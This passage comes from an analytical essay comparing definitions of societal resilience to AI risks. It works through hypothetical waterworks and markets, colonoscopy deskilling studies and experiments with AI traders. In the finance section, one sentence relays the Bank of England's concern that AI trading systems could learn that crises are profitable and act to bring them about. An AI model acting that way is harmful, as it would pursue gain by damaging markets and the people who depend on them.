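| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Resist | Prevention of shocks |
| Dividing a network so that an attack cannot spread | Absorb | Basin size |
| Restoring computers from offline backups | Recover | Return speed |
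| Reporting cyber incidents so that others can learn from them | Adapt | Adaptive capacity |
| Legal liability for undisclosed deepfakes | Adapt | Prevention of shocks |

The categories overlap, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues acknowledge. Offline backups may let a company recover in a week from a shock that it might otherwise never recover from, so they can both speed recovery and widen the range of shocks it can recover from.

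A more important difficulty is that a society needs some adaptive capacity to pass a liability law, but having the law does not make people better at changing their rules next time. The report describes adaptation measures as ones that "transform societal systems", yet its examples include insurance and technical standards, which would leave most systems recognizable. None of its examples resembles the Zimbabwean ranchers' switch from cattle to tourism.

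For job losses, the suggestions include unemployment insurance and retraining. These are sensible if displaced workers can move to other jobs. If AI permanently reduces the demand for human work, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, employment may never recover to its former level, and the insurance would have to become more like a pension.

The report also shows why fast recovery in one sector isn't enough. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports resumed operations fairly quickly, but road and rail delays kept airline employees from getting to work, so flights were still late. An official who timed the airports' repairs would have overestimated how quickly air travel recovered.

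Bengio, Clare and colleagues say there is little concrete evidence on how well most of these measures work against AI risks. Better evidence would still have to test the specific function in question. For example, a drill showing that a hospital can restore its records within a day doesn't show whether it could treat patients for a month without them.

The 2026 *Singapore Consensus*, a related international agenda for AI safety research, uses a narrower meaning (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). It made societal resilience a separate area of research because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. It describes this area as "preparing and hardening societal systems for failures and misuse". Hardening is mostly resistance, meaning that it makes a system harder to move. The work includes monitoring how people use AI, responding to incidents and patching vulnerable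 software faster. Faster patching has become urgent because new models abruptly increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. The agenda also includes screening DNA orders in this area, although screening is a form of prevention.

### How "identity" became "harm"

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI is a tool people can keep under control, like electricity or the internet. It calls for resilience to be "the overarching approach to catastrophic risks". Its definition of resilience comes from *Resilience: A New Tool in the Risk Governance Toolbox* (2017), by the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, who took part of it from ecology.

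Marchant and Stevens use several definitions of resilience. They begin with the capacity to recover after harm. Later they quote the U.S. National Academies, whose definition includes the ability to plan for, absorb, recover from and adapt to adverse events. Finally, they quote an ecological definition from a 2006 paper by Brian Walker and colleagues, in which a resilient system experiences shocks while keeping "essentially the same function, structure, feedbacks, and therefore identity".

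Marchant and Stevens's main illustration of resilience is a storm that cuts off electricity. Resilience in this example means that few households lose power and that the company quickly reconnects those that do. These are resistance and return speed, the two parts of Holling's *engineering* resilience. Marchant and Stevens also distinguish risk regulation, which tries to make harm less likely, from resilience, which limits the severity or duration of harm once something has gone wrong.

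Narayanan and Kapoor quote the passage that contains the ecological definition and then give their own version, in which resilience requires minimizing both the severity of harm and the likelihood of harm when shocks occur. Their version omits duration and adds likelihood, which Marchant and Stevens assigned to a different tool. This is the likelihood that a shock will do harm, not that a shock will happen, so reducing it is not the same as preventing shocks. If "harm" meant leaving the regime, minimizing this likelihood would be close to maximizing basin stability, the share of shocks from which a system returns.

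But harm and regime change are different. A recession can do great harm without changing how a country is governed, and a comfortable population can lose its influence over the government without much visible harm. Suppose half of all shocks do Calder 2 units of harm under one policy, 2% do 50 units under another, and the rest do none. Both policies average 1 unit of harm per shock. If the 50 units stand for permanent emergency rule, the ecological definition gives parliament a reason to prefer the first policy, while the average doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust probability estimates for AI risks, so they might refuse to do this calculation, but an agency that adopted their wording could easily do it.

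The change of meaning also affects how much experimentation looks safe. Marchant and Stevens favor trial and error, and in 2017 they considered AI best managed this way because the dangers of superintelligence were "diffuse and distant". They also accept that the case for precaution is much stronger when the likely harm is serious and irreversible. That looks like a small exception if resilience means return speed. But if it means basin size, the main question is whether the next error will be reversible, and a record of earlier recoveries may be as misleading as it was for Calder's automated registry.

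People who agree on using *sunset provisions* can still use them for opposite purposes. Marchant and Stevens recommend that a regulatory program end unless an agency renews it. Calder's law would instead end the AI system's authority unless parliament renewed it. Both make people reconsider an old decision, but if nobody acts, the technology loses its rules under Marchant and Stevens's proposal and is switched off under Calder's.

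Several of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals fit the ecological and adaptive conceptions. Protecting the free press maintains a slow variable, and protecting whistleblowers helps people learn about problems. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a good argument about response diversity when they oppose *nonproliferation*, which means limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI. If most applications rely on a few models, one flaw can affect all of them, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

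Narayanan and Kapoor count removing dangerous capabilities from models as nonproliferation, which they think reduces resilience, with limited exceptions. In contrast, the *Singapore Consensus* lists durable removal of dangerous knowledge from openly released models as a research priority. Narayanan and Kapoor favor open releases, pursued cautiously and with a readiness to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. But nobody can recall a model once other people have downloaded it, so open releases may add variety while removing the option of changing course.

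### Reforming institutions to keep them

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and say it must become central. They combine it with institutional reform, arguing that institutions are an important source of stability but need serious changes "to keep serving their purpose".

That phrase restores something like identity, since the purpose persists while the rules change. It also adds adaptive capacity, which the 2025 version left out. Kapoor and colleagues criticize people who treat preserving the status quo as a goal in itself, and mention bans on AI-enabled legal advice. They would probably approve if Calder replaced its payment system, but not if it kept its clerks out of habit.

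Reform can weaken protections as well as strengthen them. Kapoor and colleagues expect slow organizations to limit the pace of AI's effects, and they accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. Removing a bottleneck might therefore leave society less time to recover between shocks. Their example of a bottleneck is clinical trials, which could delay the benefits of drugs that AI discovers. Part of that delay exists to catch dangerous drugs, but some may come from a paperwork backlog. Anyone who wants faster trials for the sake of resilience has to distinguish between the two.

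### Measuring a country, then a company

The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, by Milan Gandhi and colleagues, separates more of the parts. *Vulnerability* covers background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm, such as reliance on digital services. *Coping capacity* covers the resources for absorbing a shock and recovering soon afterwards, so it combines basin size with return speed. *Adaptive capacity* covers longer-term policies, including ones that make harm less likely.

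Gandhi and colleagues note a tension between preserving a system and changing it, but they include transformative capacity, which development researchers had treated separately, under adaptive capacity. Their suggested indicators for it include AI-driven threat prediction and continuous training programs. These could be very useful for keeping a country as it is, but they are weak evidence of whether its people could build a different kind of country if they had to.

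Gandhi and colleagues ran a trial on Australia using public data about cyber, chemical and biological risks. They found room for improvement in medical stockpiles, the screening of purchases that could help someone make a weapon, and the government's own cybersecurity. They did not attempt a total score. Their main practical problem was that they had no standard for adequate resilience and no comparable scores for other countries, so they could not say whether Australia was resilient enough.

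Many of the sources Gandhi and colleagues used were international rankings, which cannot detect a decline that happens everywhere at once. Many arguments about AI predict that kind of decline. Suppose a country ranks third out of ten for the number of clerks who can settle payments by hand. If AI leads all ten countries to lose half of these clerks, the country still ranks third. An absolute standard, such as the ability to keep payments going for thirty days without software, would detect the loss. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that future versions could follow indicators over time, which would also help.

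In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) adapted the framework to companies that supply AI agents. They searched 21 public Microsoft documents for evidence on 16 indicators and found 142 relevant passages. The contributions they found were mostly to adaptive capacity, partly because half of the indicators belong to that category.

Microsoft's documents had strong coverage of areas where resilience fitted its product strategy, such as security products and controls on agents' identities. Coverage was weaker for emergency shutdown obligations, remedies for people harmed, and disclosure of incidents. Many high-risk uses required an internal notification but were not prohibited. The documents show what Microsoft has disclosed, which may differ from what it does.

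Simons and colleagues also warn that "societal resilience" could become an empty buzzword. One objection is that the term can make a technology seem inevitable and pass responsibility to the people told to adjust to it. This is more specific than the usual complaint about resilience and power, and their findings give it some support, since Microsoft's guidance shifted responsibility for safe deployment to its customers. A course on adapting to AI agents may make Calder's bank clerks more resilient, but it would be a poor substitute for an off switch.

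### Two plans for a waterworks

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) call for resilience in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper on American infrastructure. They worry about infrastructure that comes to depend on AI, and they expect people to have fewer opportunities to step in or reverse course as AI displaces workers. They want safeguards now, before changes become too expensive. In ecological terms, dependence is a slow variable and the rising cost of reversal resembles hysteresis, so their concern is mainly about basin size.

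The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (2026) warns that attackers are using AI to find weaknesses in industrial equipment faster than traditional defenses can respond. It recommends, among other things, making it easier to use AI defenses in the systems that control such equipment.

Suppose that Calder's waterworks suffers ten small cyberattacks a year. Each one disrupts water treatment, and people have to boil their water for two days while engineers fix it. An AI defense system would cut this to two hours. But after a few years of relying on it, the staff can no longer run the pumps by hand, which they could once do for a month. If the AI supplier then fails for ten days, the town's tanks run out after three days and the taps are dry for a week.

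Over thirty years with one such failure, the town would have to boil its water for 600 days without the AI system. With the system, it would have to boil water for 25 days and would have no water for 7. An official who measures average disruption will want AI in every waterworks in the country, while one who worries about the longest survivable failure might limit how many pumps AI can control, or refuse to approve the system until the waterworks guarantees enough trained staff. Both could honestly say their policy promotes resilience. Under the framework that Simons and colleagues use, the system's wide reach would add to vulnerability and its defensive use would add to transformative capacity.

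The attacks may not stay at ten a year either. Bengio, Clare and colleagues point out that tools for finding software vulnerabilities can help attackers as well as defenders. If attacks rose to a hundred a year, people would have to boil their water for 250 days over the thirty years, even with the AI system. That is still much better than 600 days, but 600 may no longer be the right comparison, because widespread use of AI may have caused the increase in attacks.

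The waterworks could install the system and also hold monthly drills with the pumps. Neither paper rules this out, and it is probably the best plan. But it costs more, and a subsidy for each automated pump will not lead the waterworks to adopt it.

### The case for a broad definition

Broad definitions of resilience help people agree. More than 100 experts advised on the *International AI Safety Report*, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations. They would have had trouble agreeing on whether society has a threshold, but they could all support offline backups and incident reporting. Narayanan and Kapoor think experts are unlikely ever to reach a consensus about AI risk, and they favor policies that remain useful even if some assumptions are wrong.

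A broad definition also covers more of what can go wrong. If screening misses one attack in five, and hospitals fail to contain one in five of those, only one attack in 25 gets past both. This assumes the two failures are independent. In Japan they weren't, because the backup generators depended on the seawalls. Still, a list of four functions may help an official who has spent the whole budget on screening notice that the other three have received nothing.

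The trouble begins when someone treats the list as a single quantity. Imagine that Calder scores its payment system out of ten for each function before and after automation:

| | Resist | Absorb | Recover | Adapt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 22 |
| After | 6 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 24 |

The total has risen, even though the country can now survive only a much shorter failure of the software. Gandhi and colleagues were wise not to add up their indicators for Australia, but leaving out a total does not solve the whole problem. A minister can still cite the two scores that rose, omit the one that fell, and accurately say that the reform improved the country's ability to resist and recover. A claim about resilience in general is hard to refute when a gain on any one indicator can support it.

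Governments could keep the broad definition and require every proposal to specify its expected losses as well as its gains. For the waterworks, the gain might be that treatment failures would last two hours instead of two days, and the loss that the town could manage without its supplier for only three days instead of a month. Officials would still disagree about whether to approve the system, but they would all be weighing the same gain against the same loss.

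## Medical diagnosis and finance under the three conceptions

The waterworks figures were imaginary, but researchers have begun to collect real ones on work that people share with AI. Some of the most direct come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and looks for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. Clinics already record the *detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Researchers can use this rate to check for *deskilling*, the loss of a skill through reliance on a machine.

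### Four Polish clinics

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The clinics used the AI on some days and not others, so their doctors still did some colonoscopies unaided. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before AI arrived with 648 from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

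The detection rate in unaided examinations fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less focused when they have to work without it. But Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which gave the clinics room for more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 diagnostic examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that a heavier workload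 may have tired the doctors or left them less time. However, these counts exclude the screening examinations done before the suspension, so the total workload may have risen much less than the number of diagnostic examinations.

A change in the patients is a better rival explanation, because people from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks differences between the two groups of patients probably remain after the adjustments. Zhou also notes that the study has no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which can greatly affect what they find. The clinic with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, which may partly be because ordinary months tend to follow unusually good ones.

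Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, which is better than the 22.4% without it but no better than the 28.4% they had achieved before they had AI. A randomized trial had found that the same system raises detection by about a fifth, so something seems to have lowered detection both with and without AI. The doctors may have looked less carefully even when the AI was on. A change in the patients would have had the same effect without any loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another possibility, that trials overstate the benefit of AI because the doctors in them do worse than usual on their unaided examinations.

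### Taking the AI away again

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics who worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Across 5,013 colonoscopies, they counted how often the doctors found at least one polyp (any growth) measuring five millimeters or more.

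| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group ended up significantly better or worse than it began. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, deskilling is a displacement from which doctors recover once they stop using AI.

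The result does not rule out deskilling. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors' final rate runs from about 23% to 31%, so they could have lost five points, nearly as much as the doctors in Poland. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. That group had also gained well over a year of practice by then, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

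A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the Polish one. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one center for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The doctors worked both with and without AI throughout, much as in Poland, yet their unaided detection did not decline. Among doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25%, it kept improving. Using AI on some days therefore does not always cause a decline in unaided detection, though three years of ordinary practice might have offset one. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers suggest that doctors may even have learned from the AI, but consider the studies of deskilling too different from one another to support a definite conclusion.

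*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that more research is needed to confirm the effect (*Is AI ruining our skills?*, 2026). The Polish result is a good reason to keep measuring clinicians' skill without AI, but a change in patients explains it at least as well as deskilling does.

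### A loss that appears only in an outage

A clinic that always uses AI would have trouble noticing deskilling. Suppose a doctor working alone finds 80% of growths, the AI finds 90%, and their misses are independent. Together they find 98%. If the doctor's detection rate alone falls to 60%, the two together still find 96%. But when the AI is down, the doctor now misses 40% of growths instead of 20%.

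A hospital that looks only at average detection has little reason to worry about this. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a randomized study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the hospitals of the US Veterans Health Administration (VA). The detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 facilities that received AI, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 that did not. Suppose that AI raises detection by those 4.2 points whenever it is working, and that detection drops 6 points below its original level, as in Poland, whenever it is not. Average detection would still be higher than before AI unless the tool was unavailable for more than 41% of examinations.

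Whether a hospital could get through a long outage depends on the size of its basin, which in turn depends on what counts as failure. According to Zhou, the target adenoma detection rate for American doctors is 35%. After a fall of 6 points, the VA facilities would still detect adenomas in about 45% of unaided examinations, but the same fall would put a clinic that started at 38% below the target.

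The VA has since decided to buy AI for all its facilities. This is a reasonable response to the results, but it will make deskilling harder to study there, because it will leave no facilities without AI for comparison. Jason Dominitz, who led the study, considers it an open question whether AI makes experienced doctors worse at finding growths on their own.

### Skills that nobody learns

A clinic can also lose skill without any doctor getting worse. Suppose a clinic has 20 doctors who each notice 80% of growths without AI. Every year one retires, and the replacement, who has always worked with AI, notices only 60% without it. After ten years, the average unaided rate has fallen to 70%, while detection with AI has fallen only from 98% to 97%. A study that followed individual doctors would find no deskilling.

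All three colonoscopy studies would have missed a loss of this kind. Budzyń and colleagues included only doctors who had worked at the clinics before AI arrived, Okumura and colleagues excluded examinations by novices, and the doctors in the Norwegian study had all performed at least 100 colonoscopies beforehand. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* reports that an editorial published with the VA study warns that AI could hide a trainee's lack of skill until someone takes the AI away.

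Some evidence comes from other occupations. Lenharo describes a randomized trial in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task. Those who used an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about what they had learned, compared with 67% for the others. The trial shows that people can finish a task without learning much from it, but because it covered only one task, it doesn't show what they would know after a year. An older study followed accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. They are the closest real counterparts to Calder's clerks, and their case suggests that three months may be much too short a period to detect deskilling.

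### What the colonoscopy studies test

These studies measure unaided skill, a slow variable that could affect basin size. They do not measure basin size itself, because nobody has found out how long a clinic could work without AI before it failed its patients. Return speed is nearly measurable. The Norwegian researchers could pool each doctor's first 20 examinations after the AI was removed and compare them with the next 20, to see whether detection dipped and then recovered.

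Adaptive capacity is mostly untested. Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgment, and a European society of endoscopists has published a curriculum for using AI safely. People have evidently noticed the problem, but finding out whether their remedies work would take a further study.

A better study would randomly assign trainees to start using AI either immediately or after several hundred unaided examinations. The researchers would then switch the AI off without warning, for a day at some clinics and a month at others, and measure how far detection fell and how quickly it recovered. A second doctor could review the recordings to protect patients from missed findings.

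Nothing found so far indicates a threshold. A fall of six points is a change of level, and the Norwegian results suggest, if anything, that skill comes back. A threshold might exist if clinics eventually ran out of people who could teach colonoscopy without AI, but researchers have not looked for one.

### When traders share a model

Traders affect each other through prices, whereas doctors at one clinic do not get worse because doctors at another do. In finance, the similarity between firms can therefore matter as much as the skill of each one. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warns that AI could lead firms to hold increasingly similar investments, for example because many use the same few models or data sources. It cites Jonathan Hall's argument that a market of autonomous AI traders might use information more efficiently than a human one but be less resilient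 to shocks.

A toy market can have both properties. A hundred investment firms buy shares whenever the price drops below what they think the shares are worth. But they have borrowed money, so each has to sell once the fall exceeds a certain limit. Each buyer raises the price by 0.02 percentage points a day, and each seller lowers it by the same amount. In one version, the firms use different models, and their limits are spread evenly from 5% to 25%. In the other, they share a model that sets everyone's limit at 10%.

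| Initial fall in price | Different models | Shared model |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 100 buy, price rises 2 points a day | 100 buy, price rises 2 points a day |
| 8% | 85 buy and 15 sell, price rises 1.4 points a day | 100 buy, price rises 2 points a day |
| 12% | 65 buy and 35 sell, price rises 0.6 points a day | 100 sell, price falls 2 points a day |
| 16% | 45 buy and 55 sell, price falls 0.2 points a day | 100 sell, price falls 2 points a day |

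The market with the shared model recovers faster from a fall of 8% but cannot recover from one of 12%, the same combination as in Calder's automated land registry. This depends on the shared limit. If it were 20%, the shared-model market would do at least as well in every row, but a badly chosen shared limit applies to every firm.

Selling together can also make crashes worse without creating a threshold. Suppose that every fall of 1% makes firms sell enough to cause a further fall of k%. An initial fall of 1% then grows to a total of

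1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

percent, as long as k is below 1. The total is 2% if k is 0.5 and 5% if k is 0.8. Only when k reaches 1 does the selling feed itself without limit. The Bank of England describes a stable financial system as one that "absorbs rather than amplifies shocks", and a market could fail that standard while still being far from any threshold.

The Bank was describing possibilities, as autonomous AI trading did not yet appear to be widespread in April 2025. The Bank also gave reasons why AI might help. Better risk management could mean that fewer firms have to sell in a hurry, and investment managers could use AI to offer more individual portfolios, which would make investors less alike. A more worrying possibility is that trading systems could learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely.

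### AI traders in experiments

Hansen and Lee (2025) ran laboratory-style experiments in which AI traders herded less than people did, meaning they were less likely to follow other traders instead of their own information. This is good news because herding can inflate bubbles. But firms can act alike without herding. The hundred firms with the shared model ignore one another, and they all sell at the same moment because they use the same rule.

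*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that AI traders usually kept prices near the asset's fundamental value, without the pronounced booms and busts of human markets. They also ended up with more similar amounts of wealth than human traders did, which suggests that their strategies differed less. The steady prices are an encouraging sign that such a market could handle small disturbances, but the similar strategies are a reason to worry about large ones, because a market needs somebody willing to buy when everyone else is selling.

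Experiments from 2026 are less favorable to AI traders. The AI traders in *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) had the same habits as human investors, such as expecting recent price movements to continue. *Machine Spirits* (2026) concludes that markets with AI traders can behave in many different ways, which makes bubbles hard to predict. It also concludes that traders trying to maximize their earnings may make prices more volatile.

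The choice of model and instructions may explain some of the disagreement. *Dissecting AI Trading* describes its traders' habits as "highly programmable" and suggests using instructions as a safeguard. This programmability could add to adaptive capacity, because rewriting an instruction is much easier than retraining a thousand human traders. It also means that findings about how AI traders behave may not hold for the next model or for differently worded instructions. If every firm adopted the same recommended instruction, the safeguard would make them more alike.

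These experiments mostly measure how closely prices follow fundamental value, which has more to do with return speed and constancy than with basin size. To measure basin size, researchers would have to give the traders debts and apply larger and larger shocks until the market stopped recovering. They could repeat this with different numbers of traders sharing a model. Some of the traders should be human, since *Dissecting AI Trading* leaves open whether its results apply to markets that mix people and AI.

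Regulators could run a version with firms' own systems. They would present every large firm with the same imaginary crash, collect the orders its models would place, calculate how those orders would move prices, and repeat until the selling stopped. The Bank of England has already run an exercise on how firms' reactions to a shock combine, and mentions the possibility of using future exercises to study AI.

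### Outages, bubbles and slow rules

A supplier's failure would resemble Calder's payment outage more closely than a market crash would. The Bank of England warns that if many firms depended on one AI model, its failure could leave them unable to make urgent payments. In a 2024 survey, about half of responding firms had only a "partial understanding" of the AI they used, which would make it harder for them to carry on without the AI.

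Britain's response gives some idea of its adaptive capacity. In 2021, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee advised that suppliers on which much of the financial system depends would probably need further regulation. Parliament created the powers in 2023, and regulators published the rules in November 2024. In April 2026, Meg Hillier, who chairs the parliamentary committee that oversees the Treasury, complained that the powers were "sitting unused", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The government expected to make its first decisions that year about which suppliers to cover. Britain had identified the problem and passed a law, but five years after the committee's advice, the law had not yet changed how any supplier operated. Researchers studying adaptive capacity could compare this delay across countries and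 check whether firms in the countries that acted faster keep working during the next large outage.

More recently, in July 2026, the Bank warned of a possible stock-market bubble, greater vulnerability to cyberattacks, and AI companies' complex and opaque debts, according to *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence* (Taaffe-Maguire, 2026). The bubble and the debts come from investment in AI and would exist even if no trader used it. A bubble makes a large shock more likely. Opaque debts could also make the market less able to withstand one, because lenders who do not know which borrowers are in trouble may stop lending to all of them.

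Neither the Bank's statements nor the experiments show that AI has created a threshold in finance or moved an existing one.

### From two subsystems to a society

A result for colonoscopy or share trading does not transfer to society as a whole. Researchers can study deskilling in colonoscopy because clinics were already counting adenomas. Nobody keeps a similar count of the errors that judges or tax inspectors would catch without AI, and their skills may be holding up better or worse than doctors'. The mechanisms also differ, since in medicine each doctor may know less, while in finance firms may react alike even if each has become more competent. A national index that averaged the two would not describe any system that might fail.

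Each subsystem also relies on others that studies of it assume will keep working. Suppose a hospital in Calder can work without AI for thirty days by hiring extra doctors, but for only three days if it cannot pay them. A test at the hospital would show that it can last thirty days, but it would last only three if the same outage also stopped the banks.

The opposite error is also possible, because a society can be more resilient than its parts. If one clinic closes, its patients can go to another, and a bank can fail while the payment system keeps working. To find out which effect is larger, someone would have to test the hospital and the bank in the same outage.
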